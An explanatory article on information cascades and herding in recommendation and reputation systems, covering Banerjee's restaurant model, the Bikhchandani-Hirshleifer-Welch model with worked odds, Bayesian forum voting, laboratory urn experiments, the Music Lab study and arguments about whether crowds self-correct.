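# Information cascades in recommendation and reputation systems, and whether crowds or trusted friends spread error

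## How people learn from other people's choices

An information cascade is a sequence of choices in which each person does best to follow those who chose earlier, whatever their own evidence suggests. Once a cascade starts, later choices add no information, and an early mistake can last even though the people in the sequence together hold enough evidence to correct it. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently introduced the idea into economics. Researchers have since applied it in law, finance, political science and zoology. It is directly relevant to any website where people can see what others bought, liked or rated before they decide for themselves.

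In Banerjee's example, 100 people each choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, as reliable as anyone else's, and 99 of the hints favour B. Ann, the only person whose hint favours A, happens to arrive first and goes to A. Bob comes next and infers her hint from her choice. His own hint favours B, so the two cancel out, and he goes to A because of its slight prior advantage. He would have gone to A with either hint, so Carol, who is third, learns nothing from his choice. She faces the same problem he did and also goes to A. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

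Each hint is a private signal, meaning what a person knows about an option from their own evidence before seeing what others did. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that if people could pass on their signals, later arrivals would be almost sure to choose correctly. But Carol can see only where Bob went, not the signal he had.

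The example also assumes that one restaurant is better for everybody. In practice, people's choices depend on both quality, which makes an option better for everyone, and taste, which makes it better for some people than for others. A restaurant may be full because its kitchen is good or because people in the neighbourhood like noodles. In *Heterogeneous Tastes and Social (Mis)Learning*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2023) ran two online experiments with 455 participants to test how well people tell the two apart. Participants first chose between cash ($30, $40 or $50) and a gift card for a business such as Starbucks or PetSmart. The card held either $20 or $100, and each chooser had a signal about its value that was right three times in four. Other participants then saw the choice and guessed the signal behind it.

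About half of the choosers took the card after a good signal, and almost nobody took it after a bad one. Anyone who took the card had almost certainly seen a good signal, but someone who refused it might just not like PetSmart. Observers inferred too little from acceptance and too much from refusal. They reasoned as if others' tastes were more like their own than they really were, and telling them how the chooser rated the business did not fix the error.

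### Choices, ratings and reasons

Websites display earlier users' choices and ratings, and an observer can learn different things from each. A choice, such as a click, a purchase or joining a queue, comes before the experience, so it reflects the person's private signal, their taste and whatever they had seen others do. A rating comes afterwards. Once Ann has eaten at A, she can give it two stars based on evidence she did not have when she chose it. Her rating still depends on her taste, and possibly on the ratings she saw before giving it.

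When a choice or rating comes with reasons, readers can tell whether a complaint is about quality ("the fish was off") or taste ("too spicy for me"). They can also notice when two reviewers are relying on the same newspaper column. This is the point of the advice in *Information cascades* (Johnicholas, 2009), written for readers of the discussion forum LessWrong, to "broadcast novel evidence, not conclusions."

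A recommender system is software that selects or orders items for a user, largely from records of what people chose and how they rated it. Trending feeds, for example, rank posts by measures such as views, clicks and shares. A reputation system collects ratings of sellers, hosts or contributors so that strangers can decide whom to trust. Both usually reduce many people's behaviour to a single score, such as a vote total or a star average. A user who sees only the score cannot tell whether 100 people made up their own minds or 99 of them followed the first.

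### Updating with odds

The restaurant story is easier to check in odds. Odds of 3:1 for A mean that A is three times as likely as B to be the better restaurant, a probability of 75 percent. To account for new evidence, a person multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if A is better divided by the probability of seeing it if B is better.

Suppose that each diner's signal is right 80 percent of the time. A signal for A then turns up in 80 percent of cases when A is better and in 20 percent of cases when B is better, so its ratio is 4:1. A signal for B has the ratio 1:4. Ann starts from the prior odds and multiplies:

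51:49 × 4:1 = 204:49, or roughly 4:1 for A.

Bob counts Ann's signal and then his own:

51:49 × 4:1 × 1:4 = 51:49.

The odds slightly favour A, so Bob goes there. Carol learns nothing from his choice, because he would have made it with either signal. Its ratio is therefore 1:1, and multiplying by it leaves her odds unchanged. If her own signal is for B, she is back at 51:49. If all 100 diners had shared their signals, the 99 ratios of 1:4 would have outweighed the single 4:1, and the odds would have been about 10<sup>59</sup> to 1 in favour of B.

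### Other reasons why people act alike

A crowd in one restaurant does not prove that a cascade is under way. Herding is the wider term for any movement of choices or ratings toward earlier ones, whatever the cause. A diner who is partly swayed by a queue, but would still walk away if the place looked bad enough through the window, is herding but is not in a cascade.

Fishman and Gneezy (2011), in *A Field Study of Social Learning*, observed a setting close to Banerjee's restaurant example. Two adjacent fast-food restaurants served very similar food, mostly to students at a nearby university. At the start of the academic year, when many customers knew neither restaurant, the relative length of the queues significantly affected where newcomers went. By the middle of the year, when most customers had eaten at both, it had no significant effect. This is what one would expect if people use the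 queue as information only until they have their own. The result is evidence that customers learned from others, but it does not establish that any of them stopped using their private signal altogether.

A restaurant can fill up without diners copying each other, for instance when all 100 have read the same review. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. They may also both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Or they may have become friends because both like thrills, an example of homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. Restraining Joey would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey's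 choice influences his. Shalizi and Thomas prove that without this kind of intervention, researchers in general cannot separate influence from unobserved similarity unless they make strong assumptions. Similarly, when two friends praise the same film, their agreement alone doesn't show that one influenced the other.

People sometimes benefit directly from doing the same as others. Easley and Kleinberg (2012), in *Network Effects*, distinguish this benefit from copying others for information. The standard example is driving on the same side of the road. A diner who learns for certain that restaurant B is better leaves the queue at restaurant A, but a driver with perfect knowledge of both sides of the road still keeps to the side everyone else uses. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992 that such a convention grows more robust the longer it lasts, whereas a little new public information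 may be enough to overturn a cascade, because the cascade rests on the evidence of very few people.

Social pressure depends on an audience. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines aloud after a group of the experimenter's confederates had all given a plainly wrong answer. Many went along with the group at least some of the time. People also respond to social pressure when they state their tastes partly to show loyalty to a group. Researchers can test for social pressure by removing the audience and seeing whether the copying continues.

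Cai, Chen and Fang (2007), in *Observational Learning*, came close to separating learning from social pressure with an experiment in a Beijing restaurant chain that had about 60 hot dishes on its menu. Some tables had a plaque naming the previous week's five best-selling dishes. Demand for those dishes rose by 13 to 20 percent, according to the figures published in Cai, Chen and Fang (2009). At other branches the plaque listed five "sample dishes", three of which were in fact top sellers. This had no significant effect, so drawing attention to a dish was not enough to raise demand. The experiment did not test for pressure directly, since diners still ordered in front of their companions, but pressure is a poor explanation for copying strangers who had eaten there the week before and were no longer present.

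Position on the page is the cause most specific to websites. When a site sorts items by popularity, the top item gets clicks because of its position, and those clicks keep it there, even if nobody looks at the count. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested position and visible counts separately, using screenshots of r/popular, the trending feed of the discussion site Reddit. The 585 participants picked posts to read from sets of ten. The researchers rotated the same posts through different ranks and either showed or hid the vote and comment counts. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 lowered the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40 percent, although participants rarely named position as a reason. The vote and comment counts had no significant effect. Counts may still matter elsewhere, because every post in the experiment had already reached the top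 of the feed, so the numbers may have done little to distinguish them.

Experiments that both sort items by popularity and display counts cannot separate copying from position bias. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), which compares people with AI agents, notes that when its lists were sorted by popularity, some of the apparent copying may have been position bias, more so among the humans than among the agents.

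These causes often act together. A popular restaurant may have a good newspaper review, a queue outside and the top place in search results, and counting its customers will not show how much each contributed.

### Why independence matters

Averaging many opinions improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose 100 diners rate a restaurant, and each is typically off by one star, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the average is typically off by about a tenth of a star. If 99 of the diners copy the first, the average is typically off by a full star, even though the website still displays "100 ratings". Accuracy suffers in the same way without any copying if all the diners rely on one misleading review. Averaging also can't remove a bias that everyone shares, even if they judge independently, because it pushes all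 their ratings in the same direction.

Johnicholas applied this to votes on a forum. In the example, readers know that 60 percent of posts are good and that each reader's private judgement is wrong 20 percent of the time. A first reader who likes a post raises the odds that it is good from 6:4 to 6:1, and votes it up. A second reader who dislikes the post multiplies the initial 6:4 by 4:1 for the first reader's vote and by 1:4 for their own dislike, which gives 6:4 again. If the aim is to vote for posts that are probably good, the second reader also votes it up. The post now has two upvotes, but only the first reflects the voter's own judgement of the post.

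Commenters on the post pointed out that voters can avoid a cascade by reporting their private judgement and ignoring the consensus, which loses them nothing. Bob, by contrast, has to eat at the restaurant he picks, so he has every reason to use what he can infer from Ann. gmweinberg attributed the confusion to treating the vote as a bet when its purpose is to inform later readers. Hal Finney compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which voters who update on the consensus before voting can no longer contribute anything unbiased to it.

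### What "spreading error" can mean

The question of whether crowds or trusted friends spread error combines three separate things: being influenced, being wrong, and making others wrong. Bob is influenced because he sets his own signal aside, and he is wrong because B is better. He also makes others wrong, because his choice hides a signal that Carol could have used. If he had followed it, Carol and everyone after her would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this harm to later choosers the herd externality.

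In other cases, influence and error occur separately. If A really had been the better restaurant, Bob would have been influenced just as much and would have had a better dinner as a result. Ann was wrong without being influenced by anyone. A diner who loves very hot food may choose well for herself and still mislead an onlooker who assumes that she shares his taste.

To compare friends with crowds, we need to know how far each moves people away from their private signals, how often people end up wrong as a result, and how much later people can learn from their choices. Friends may do better than crowds on one of these measures and worse on another. For example, a friend's advice might sway Bob more than any queue would and still send him to the right restaurant more often, while Carol, watching from the street, learns less from where he goes.

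## How a cascade starts and how often it is wrong

Banerjee chose the hints in the restaurant example so that the crowd would go wrong. If the hints had been drawn at random, the crowd would often have ended up at the better restaurant. How often depends on how accurate each private signal is and on what people do when their evidence is evenly balanced. The 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues is simple enough to calculate both effects exactly.

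### The model, person by person

People decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something, such as a new farming method. Adopting costs ½ and brings a gain of either 1 or 0, so it is worthwhile whenever the evidence makes a gain of 1 more likely than not. The two gains are equally likely at the outset. Each person has a private signal, high or low, which is right with probability p. This probability is above ½ and the same for everyone, and errors in the signals are independent. People see every earlier decision but none of the earlier signals. Anyone whose evidence is balanced tosses a coin.

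Ann decides first. She has only her signal, so she adopts if it is high and rejects if it is low. Suppose she adopts. Bob infers that her signal was high. If his is also high, he adopts. If his is low, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If Ann and Bob disagreed, their signals were opposite, and Carol, like Ann, has only her own signal to go on. If they both adopted, Carol knows that Ann's signal was high and that Bob's probably was, although he may have had a low signal and tossed a coin. If Carol's own signal is low, it cancels Ann's, but Bob's choice is still some evidence for adopting, so she adopts anyway. Her decision no longer depends on her signal, which means she is in a cascade. Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob both rejected, the same reasoning leads everyone else to reject.

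A cascade starts as soon as one option leads the other by two. The order of the signals can decide the outcome. If the first four signals are high, high, low and low, everyone adopts. If they are low, low, high and high, everyone rejects, even though the combined evidence is the same.

### The chance of a wrong cascade

Suppose that adopting is in fact the right decision. The first two people can then do one of three things:

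- both adopt, with probability p² + ½p(1 − p) = ½p(1 + p)
- both reject, with probability (1 − p)² + ½p(1 − p) = ½(1 − p)(2 − p)
- disagree, with probability p(1 − p)

The term ½p(1 − p) covers the cases where Bob's signal contradicts Ann's and the coin sends him after her. If they disagree, the process starts afresh with the next two people. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore the chance that a pair both reject, divided by the chance that they agree:

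(1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²)

With p = 0.7, this is 0.195 / 0.79, or about 25 percent.

The result depends heavily on the coin. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that people follow their own signal in a tie. Bob's decision then always reveals his signal, and the first two people both reject only if both signals are wrong. The chance of a wrong cascade becomes

(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

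which is 0.09 / 0.58, or about 15.5 percent, at p = 0.7. Bob himself does no better under this rule, since either choice is equally good for him in a tie. The people after him do better because they can read his signal.

| Each signal is right | Wrong when deciding alone | Wrong cascade, coin in ties | Wrong cascade, own signal in ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43.4% | 40.1% |
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 30.8% |
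| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 15.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

In every row, someone late in the sequence does better by following the cascade than by relying on their own signal, but far worse than they could if people shared their signals. At p = 0.7, the majority of 101 independent signals is wrong less than one time in 10,000. In an earlier version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues found that, under the coin-toss rule, watching others' decisions provides less than half of the accuracy gain from sharing all the signals, and almost none of it when signals are weak.

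Cascades also start early. The chance that two people in a row disagree is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼, so the chance that ten people decide without starting a cascade is below 0.1 percent. A crowd of a million therefore usually acts on the evidence of the first few people.

### Banerjee's version

Banerjee introduced the idea with two restaurants, but in his formal model the options are all the points on a line, and only one of them pays anything. Each person has a signal with probability α. The signal is correct with probability β and otherwise indicates a random point. Later people can see which options earlier people chose, but not whether those people had a signal.

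The first person with a signal follows it. Someone without a signal can do no better than copy an earlier choice, so an option can gain a second supporter without any new evidence. The next person can't tell whether that supporter had a signal or copied. If two people have chosen the same option, a third whose signal favors an untried one does best to join them, and from then on nobody tries a new option. A person leaves the crowd only if their signal matches another option that somebody has already chosen. Two signals would never favor the same option by chance, so a match proves that the option is right.

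The paying option stays undiscovered if the first person with a signal is wrong and so is everyone who follows their own signal before the first copier arrives. The probability of this is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If half of the people have signals and half of the signals are right, the chance that nobody finds the paying option is one in three, however large the population. If only a tenth of the signals are right, the chance is about 82 percent. If people could not see each other's choices, some of them would almost certainly find the paying option in any large population, because a fraction αβ would have a correct signal and follow it, where α is the share of people with signals and β is the share of signals that are right.

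Banerjee also considered giving a larger prize to the first person to find the right option, as in academic research. People then hold out longer against the crowd, but they still follow it once it is large enough, unless the first prize is very large compared with what later finders get.

### A forum of Bayesian voters

Johnicholas's forum example is closer to a website and involves no ties. Readers start from odds of 6:4 that a post is good, judge it correctly 80 percent of the time, see the upvote and downvote counts, and vote for what is probably true. One upvote is enough to start a cascade, because the second reader and every later one will vote the post up even if they dislike it.

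A downward cascade needs a lead of two votes, while an upward cascade needs only one, because the prior favours good posts. If the first reader dislikes the post, the odds that it is good fall to 6:4 × 1:4 = 3:8, and the reader votes it down. A second reader who likes it gets 3:8 × 4:1 = 12:8 and votes it up, while one who dislikes it gets 3:32 and votes it down. So after one downvote, readers still follow their own judgement. After two in a row, a third reader who likes the post gets only 3:32 × 4:1 = 3:8 and votes it down anyway.

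To find how often each goes wrong, start with a bad post, which each reader likes with probability 0.2. The first reader likes it with this probability, and endless upvotes follow. Otherwise the post has one downvote. The second reader then either adds another, which starts a downward cascade, or votes it up, which returns the post to the starting odds. The chance of going round this loop once is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total chance of endless upvotes is therefore

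0.2 / (1 − 0.16) = 0.2 / 0.84, or about 24 percent.

For a good post to end in endless downvotes, two readers in a row must misjudge it, again allowing for returns to the start:

(0.2 × 0.2) / 0.84, or about 5 percent.

Across good and bad posts, the votes settle on the wrong verdict about 12 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if the site published only the first reader's judgement. But the crowd is more accurate than one reader only on good posts. It gives a bad post a favourable verdict 24 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one reader.

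Among posts in an upward cascade, good ones outnumber bad ones by 6 to 1, the same odds as after the first upvote. A post with 500 upvotes and no downvotes is therefore no more likely to be good than a post with one upvote.

### Finer choices and stronger signals

These figures depend on the models' assumptions, and an important one is that people have only two choices. Suppose that diners instead announced their estimate of the probability that A was the better restaurant. They start from even odds, and their signals are right 70 percent of the time. Ann, with a signal for A, would say 70 percent. Bob, with a signal for B, would say 50 percent, and Carol, also with a signal for B, would say 30 percent. Each announcement reveals the speaker's signal, so no cascade starts and later diners eventually learn the truth.

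A finer scale helps only if people have a reason to use it. In Banerjee's model the scale is as fine as possible, but nobody gains from moving slightly toward their own signal, because a near miss earns no reward. A limit on the scale can also stop learning. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, people want to choose a number equal to their belief but cannot go above ¾. Once the evidence from others is strong enough, everyone picks ¾ whatever their signal, so later choices add no information. Adding options can even make things worse if people settle on an attractive middle option before they have learned much.

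The strength of the signals also matters. If signals can take only finitely many values, and each value is possible whichever option is better, there is a limit to how convincing any one signal can be. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that a cascade is then certain to start eventually, barring exact ties in value. According to the 2021 survey, Smith and Sørensen studied more general signals in 2000. They call signals bounded if a single signal can move someone's belief only so far in either direction, and unbounded if there is no such limit.

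Suppose each person's signal is a number s between 0 and 1. If its likelihood ratio is (½ + s) : (1½ − s), even a reading of 1 only triples the odds, so the signals are bounded. If the ratio is s : (1 − s), a reading of 0.99 multiplies the odds by 99 and a reading of 0.999 by 999, so the signals are unbounded. With unbounded signals, someone will eventually have a signal strong enough to leave a mistaken crowd of any size, and later people will notice. Smith and Sørensen showed that with two choices and two possible truths, people are certain to eventually settle on the right choice if and only if signals are unbounded.

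When signals are bounded and vary continuously, people may never completely stop using them. But the chance that anyone departs from the crowd can shrink so fast that after some point nobody does, and the crowd can still be wrong. The survey calls this a limit cascade, which looks the same to an observer as an ordinary cascade.

In practice, bounded and unbounded signals may be hard to tell apart, because no amount of data can show whether overwhelming private evidence is extremely rare or does not exist. Unbounded signals also guarantee only that the crowd eventually makes the correct choice. If very strong signals are rare enough, the expected wait for the first correct choice can be infinite, which is little better than a permanent error for a product that people will buy for two years.

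### Who sees whom, and who knows more

In the basic model everyone sees the full history, although the difference between the numbers of adoptions and rejections is enough to work out what to do. But many public counts leave out rejections. For example, it is fairly easy to find out how many people bought a Tesla but hard to find out how many considered one and decided against it. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which people see only the number of earlier adoptions and don't know how many people decided before them. In this model a cascade of rejection can't start, and in a large population a cascade of adoption is almost certain, whether or not the product is any good. If people have some idea of how many decided before them, a low count becomes evidence against the product and cascades can go either way.

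Seeing a random sample of earlier choices does not solve the problem either. Once a single sampled choice is more reliable than a private signal, people copy what they see, so the next person's sample is no more informative. A wrong cascade can also last forever when each person tells the next one their signal, because the earlier choices can eventually outweigh both that signal and the next person's own.

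A slight improvement in one person's information can make almost everybody's decisions worse. Suppose that Ann's signal is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, and that they all know this. If Bob's signal contradicts Ann's, he no longer has a tie to break. He follows her because her signal is more accurate, and everyone else does the same. The whole crowd is then wrong 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 or 15.5 percent when Ann was no better than the others.

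If Ann went second, her choice would start a cascade immediately only if it matched the first person's, so the crowd would act on at least two signals instead of one. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the juniors from following their elders. People who can choose when to act may well go in the opposite order, because those with the best information have the least to gain from waiting to see what others do. In one model in the survey, nobody moves until the best-informed person acts, and then everyone else follows at once.

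The basic model also gives everyone a signal for free. If Bob had to pay even a small amount for his, he would not buy it, since even a signal that contradicted Ann's would only produce a tie. Carol would reason the same way, and the crowd's choices would again depend on Ann's signal alone. This is a realistic concern wherever forming an opinion takes effort, as when people must read a long post before voting on it.

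### Why cascades are fragile

A cascade starts when the evidence from others is only just strong enough to outweigh one private signal. In the coin-toss version with p = 0.7, two adoptions have a likelihood ratio of 0.595:0.195, or about 3:1 in favour of adopting. Someone with a low signal multiplies this by 3:7 and gets 1.3:1, which narrowly favours adopting. This margin stays the same however many people adopt afterwards. A public report against adopting would therefore make people with low signals reject, even if such reports were right only 58 percent of the time, and choices would begin to carry information again.

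If people follow their own signal when the evidence is tied, a cascade rests on slightly more evidence, and breaking it takes a report about as strong as one private signal. Whether or not they do, the size of the crowd doesn't affect how much evidence is needed to break the cascade. A later person with much better information can also break it, as can a suspicion that circumstances have changed.

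Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public news would help a sequence of 1,000 people whose signals are right 75 percent of the time. Without news, 81 percent of cascades are correct. This rises to 86 percent with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and to 98 percent with ten, even though each public signal is no more accurate than a private one. Once a cascade has begun, public news benefits everyone because people's choices were revealing no new information. But before the first decision, a weak public hint can do harm, as Ann's slightly better signal can, by making people stop using their own signals sooner.

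A possible real-world case is a village in New Mexico, where researchers followed 84 corn growers from 1945 to 1949. A new hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from zero to 60 percent in two years. Two years later it had fallen to 3 percent, because the villagers had decided the hybrid tasted worse. The speed of the reversal fits a fragile cascade, but the growers had eaten the corn by then, so each may have acted on personal experience without ever having copied anyone.

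### When people mistake copies for evidence

A cascade's fragility depends on people understanding that most of the crowd was copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise a 2010 model by Eyster and Rabin in which people lack this understanding. Each person believes that everyone before them relied only on a private signal, which is often called naive herding.

In the two-choice model, naive people would make the same choices as rational ones, because both follow the crowd once it leads by two, so wrong cascades would be just as common. But naive people would be more sure of their choices. With p = 0.7, a rational person who sees ten adoptions in a row knows that only the first two matter and treats them as evidence of about 3:1 in favor of adopting. A naive person counts all ten as separate signals and gets (7/3)<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 4,800:1. A single contrary report will not change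 this person's mind, and every new copier makes the next person harder to persuade.

Naive herding also removes the benefit of finer choices. Suppose again that people announce their exact beliefs. Bob's announcement combines his own signal with Ann's. Carol treats it as Bob's signal alone and adds it to Ann's announcement, so she counts Ann's signal twice. Dan adds up what Ann, Bob and Carol announced and counts Ann's signal four times. The count doubles with each further person, reaching 256 for the tenth. Rational people would learn the truth from these announcements, but naive people become certain of whatever the first few signals suggested.

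Real people presumably fall in between, aware that some others copied but unsure how many. The survey describes a 2016 model by Bohren in which some people look at what others did and some do not. Those who look eventually choose correctly if they judge roughly how many others were copying. If they badly underestimate the copying, they can become convinced of something false. If they badly overestimate it, they never settle, because they dismiss even a large majority as imitation and a few dissenters are enough to change their minds.

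Other mistakes can improve the crowd's decisions. Suppose the first ten people are so overconfident that each follows their own signal. They do worse than they could have, but their choices reveal ten signals. The eleventh person can add their own signal and go with the majority, which is wrong only about 8 percent of the time when p = 0.7.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can see the private signals, which they rarely can on a website. Anderson and Holt turned the model into a game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Participants took turns publicly guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using, and earned money if they were right. Before guessing, each participant saw a private draw from the urn and knew the earlier guesses. If the early guesses agreed, a participant whose draw suggested the other urn did best to ignore it and follow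 those guesses. These rational cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made them possible.

Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the game and added a version that rewarded participants for agreeing with others. They observed substantial cascades in that version too, but agreement there is weaker evidence of learning, since the payment gave people a reason to conform whatever they believed. Even in the original game, a guess that matches the majority may simply reflect the participant's own draw. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, addressed this by also eliciting participants' beliefs and by using signals on a continuous scale instead of two colours of ball.

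A larger body of data suggests that people in these games follow others too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and estimated from the results which choice would have paid best in each situation. When it was best to follow others against their own signal, participants did so less than half of the time. On average, they went against their signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1, although any odds above 1:1 should have been enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker reported that participants in these situations earned 53 percent of what they could have, hardly better than guessing.

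Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected in a comment on the paper that this test could find errors where there were none, because it used estimates of the prior odds and the accuracy of the signals instead of the true values, which the experimenters had set and told participants. In the published version of the comment, they used the true values. People still departed from rational expectations, but by significantly less than Weizsäcker had found, so the direction of the error seems better established than its size.

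Watching others can also help in a way that the cascade models leave out. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues had participants make repeated decisions using public data. In a second setting, participants had the same data and could also see others' past choices. These choices added no information to the data, so a perfect reasoner would have ignored them, but participants made the best choice more often when they could see what others had chosen. One likely reason is that the data were hard to interpret, and imitation let people benefit from others who had interpreted them well. The result does not contradict the cascade models, because participants had no private evidence for copying to hide, but it does mean that less copying is not always better.

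### If people are not Bayesian

A common objection to all of this is that real people do not multiply likelihood ratios. They don't have to. In the basic model, the rational rule is to follow your own signal unless one option is ahead by two, and anyone who can count can apply it. A different rule changes how often cascades are wrong. If people wait for a lead of m before ignoring their signals, and follow their own signal until then, the chance of a wrong cascade is

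(1 − p)<sup>m</sup> / (p<sup>m</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>)

This makes it possible to estimate the effect of Weizsäcker's 2:1 threshold. Suppose that signals are right 60 percent of the time, so that each is worth 3:2. After two adoptions, the odds that a low signal is wrong are only 3:2. A rational person with that signal would follow the crowd, but someone with a 2:1 threshold would not. After three adoptions the odds are 9:4, and that person would follow too. If everyone behaved like this, cascades would need a lead of three, and the share of wrong ones would fall from 31 to 23 percent. People who held out would make some bad decisions, but those who came later would benefit.

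Naive herding is the opposite mistake, and the same person can make both. Someone who trusts their own signal too much will resist the first two or three people ahead of them. But if they also treat every later copier as an independent judge, they will follow a crowd of a hundred even when they see a report that should change their mind. Most laboratory games are too short to show much of this second mistake. It could matter more than the first on popular websites, where counts run to thousands.

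## When popularity corrects an early error and when it preserves one

Popular websites have the large crowds that laboratory games lack, but if a mediocre song tops the charts, nobody can rerun the year to see whether a different song would have won. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by building a music website, Music Lab, and running several copies of it at once with different visitors.

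### The Music Lab experiment

The site offered 48 songs by obscure bands. The researchers left out any band that had toured widely, and two experts in popular music recognised none of the rest. Visitors, most of them American teenagers and young adults, had to start playing a song before they could download it for free, and they rated it from one to five stars while it played. On average they listened to three or four songs and downloaded one.

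The site randomly assigned a fifth of its visitors to an independent world, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else went to one of eight worlds where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero and each world developed separately, so the eight worlds were eight histories of the same market.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 visitors each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single list, with the most downloaded songs at the top in the worlds with counts and a random order in the independent world.

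Salganik and colleagues measure a song's "quality" by its share of downloads in the independent world, but that share also reflects the tastes of the people who happened to visit. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, prefer the word "appeal". Their example is an acoustic ballad, "Life's Mystery", which finished in the bottom half in six of the eight list worlds but came fifth and sixth in two further worlds with older and more international visitors. In these experiments, the "worse" of two options is the one that fewer people choose independently.

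Two measures summarise the results. The Gini coefficient shows how unequally the downloads are spread across songs. If m<sub>i</sub> is the share of song i and there are S songs, it is

G = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |m<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>j</sub>| / 2S

The measure of inequality is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song has all of them. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, taken over all pairs of worlds and all songs. For the independent world, the researchers repeatedly split the visitors into two random halves and compared the halves.

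The original paper shows both measures only in charts. Borghesi and Bouchaud's *Of Songs and Men* gives approximate averages, and Salganik and Watts give the range of Gini coefficients across worlds.

| | Independent | Grid with counts | List sorted by counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | about 0.22 | about 0.35 (0.28 to 0.42) | about 0.50 (0.45 to 0.56) |
| Unpredictability, in percentage points | about 0.45 | about 0.8 | about 1.3 |

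With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1 percent, so a difference of 1.3 points between two list worlds is more than half the average song's share. The 0.45 points in the independent world reflect only chance differences between groups of visitors. Visible counts clearly increased both inequality and unpredictability. Every list world was more unequal than every grid world, but the rise in unpredictability from grid to list fell just short of statistical significance.

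The most appealing songs still never did very badly, and the least appealing never did extremely well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere.

Download counts strongly affected which songs people tried. In the grid worlds, a visitor had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7 percent chance of listening to an average one. In the list worlds, the chance was almost 50 percent for the top song and about 5 percent for one in the middle. After listening, visitors to the list worlds downloaded the song 40 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent in the independent world. Because visitors listen before they download, the crowd can correct itself, since someone who tries a popular song and dislikes it adds nothing to its count. Banerjee's diners, by contrast, added to the crowd at restaurant A before tasting the food.

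Position bias may explain part of the effect in the list worlds. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites a later experiment by Abeliuk and colleagues in which ranking did more than the counts to make success unpredictable. In the model in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), a market that ranks songs by quality becomes entirely predictable even though people copy each other.

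### False rankings

In Music Lab, early leads arose by chance, and the leading song was often a good one. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a harder test, a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which they deliberately gave bad songs the lead. They let true download counts build up, then inverted the ranking in two worlds. The first song swapped counts and positions with the 48th, the second with the 47th, and so on. Each new download then added to the false counts.

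For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, because inflated counts attracted downloads the songs would not otherwise have had. But the best songs recovered in the long run, even after restarting at the bottom of a list that visitors had to scroll through.

### The case for self-correction

Van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that such recoveries are the normal outcome, because the worse option gets a smaller share of new choices than it had of past ones. Suppose that only 15 percent of people would choose the worse option, A, on their own, but 95 percent of the first people happen to choose it. If newcomers end up halfway between their own preferences and the crowd, 55 percent of them choose A. That is far more than 15 percent but still less than 95, so A's overall share falls. Once there have been as many newcomers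 as first choosers, it is down to 75 percent. The next newcomers see a weaker signal, and only 45 percent of them choose A. The process continues until A is back at 15 percent.

Option A can keep its lead only if, at some share of choices above half, newcomers choose it at least as often as earlier people did. So proving that people copy each other doesn't prove that a crowd will stay wrong.

Van de Rijt applied this test to six earlier experimental studies, and influence fell short of the requirement in each. In Asch's line experiments, 37 percent of participants gave the wrong answer after everyone before them had given it. When one of the others gave the right answer, this fell to 9 percent. Goeree and colleagues ran an urn game with groups of 20 or 40 players. When about 90 percent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of the next guesses were wrong too. When 64 percent of earlier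 guesses were wrong, 57 percent of the next guesses were wrong. This fits Weizsäcker's finding that players in such games follow others less than they should.

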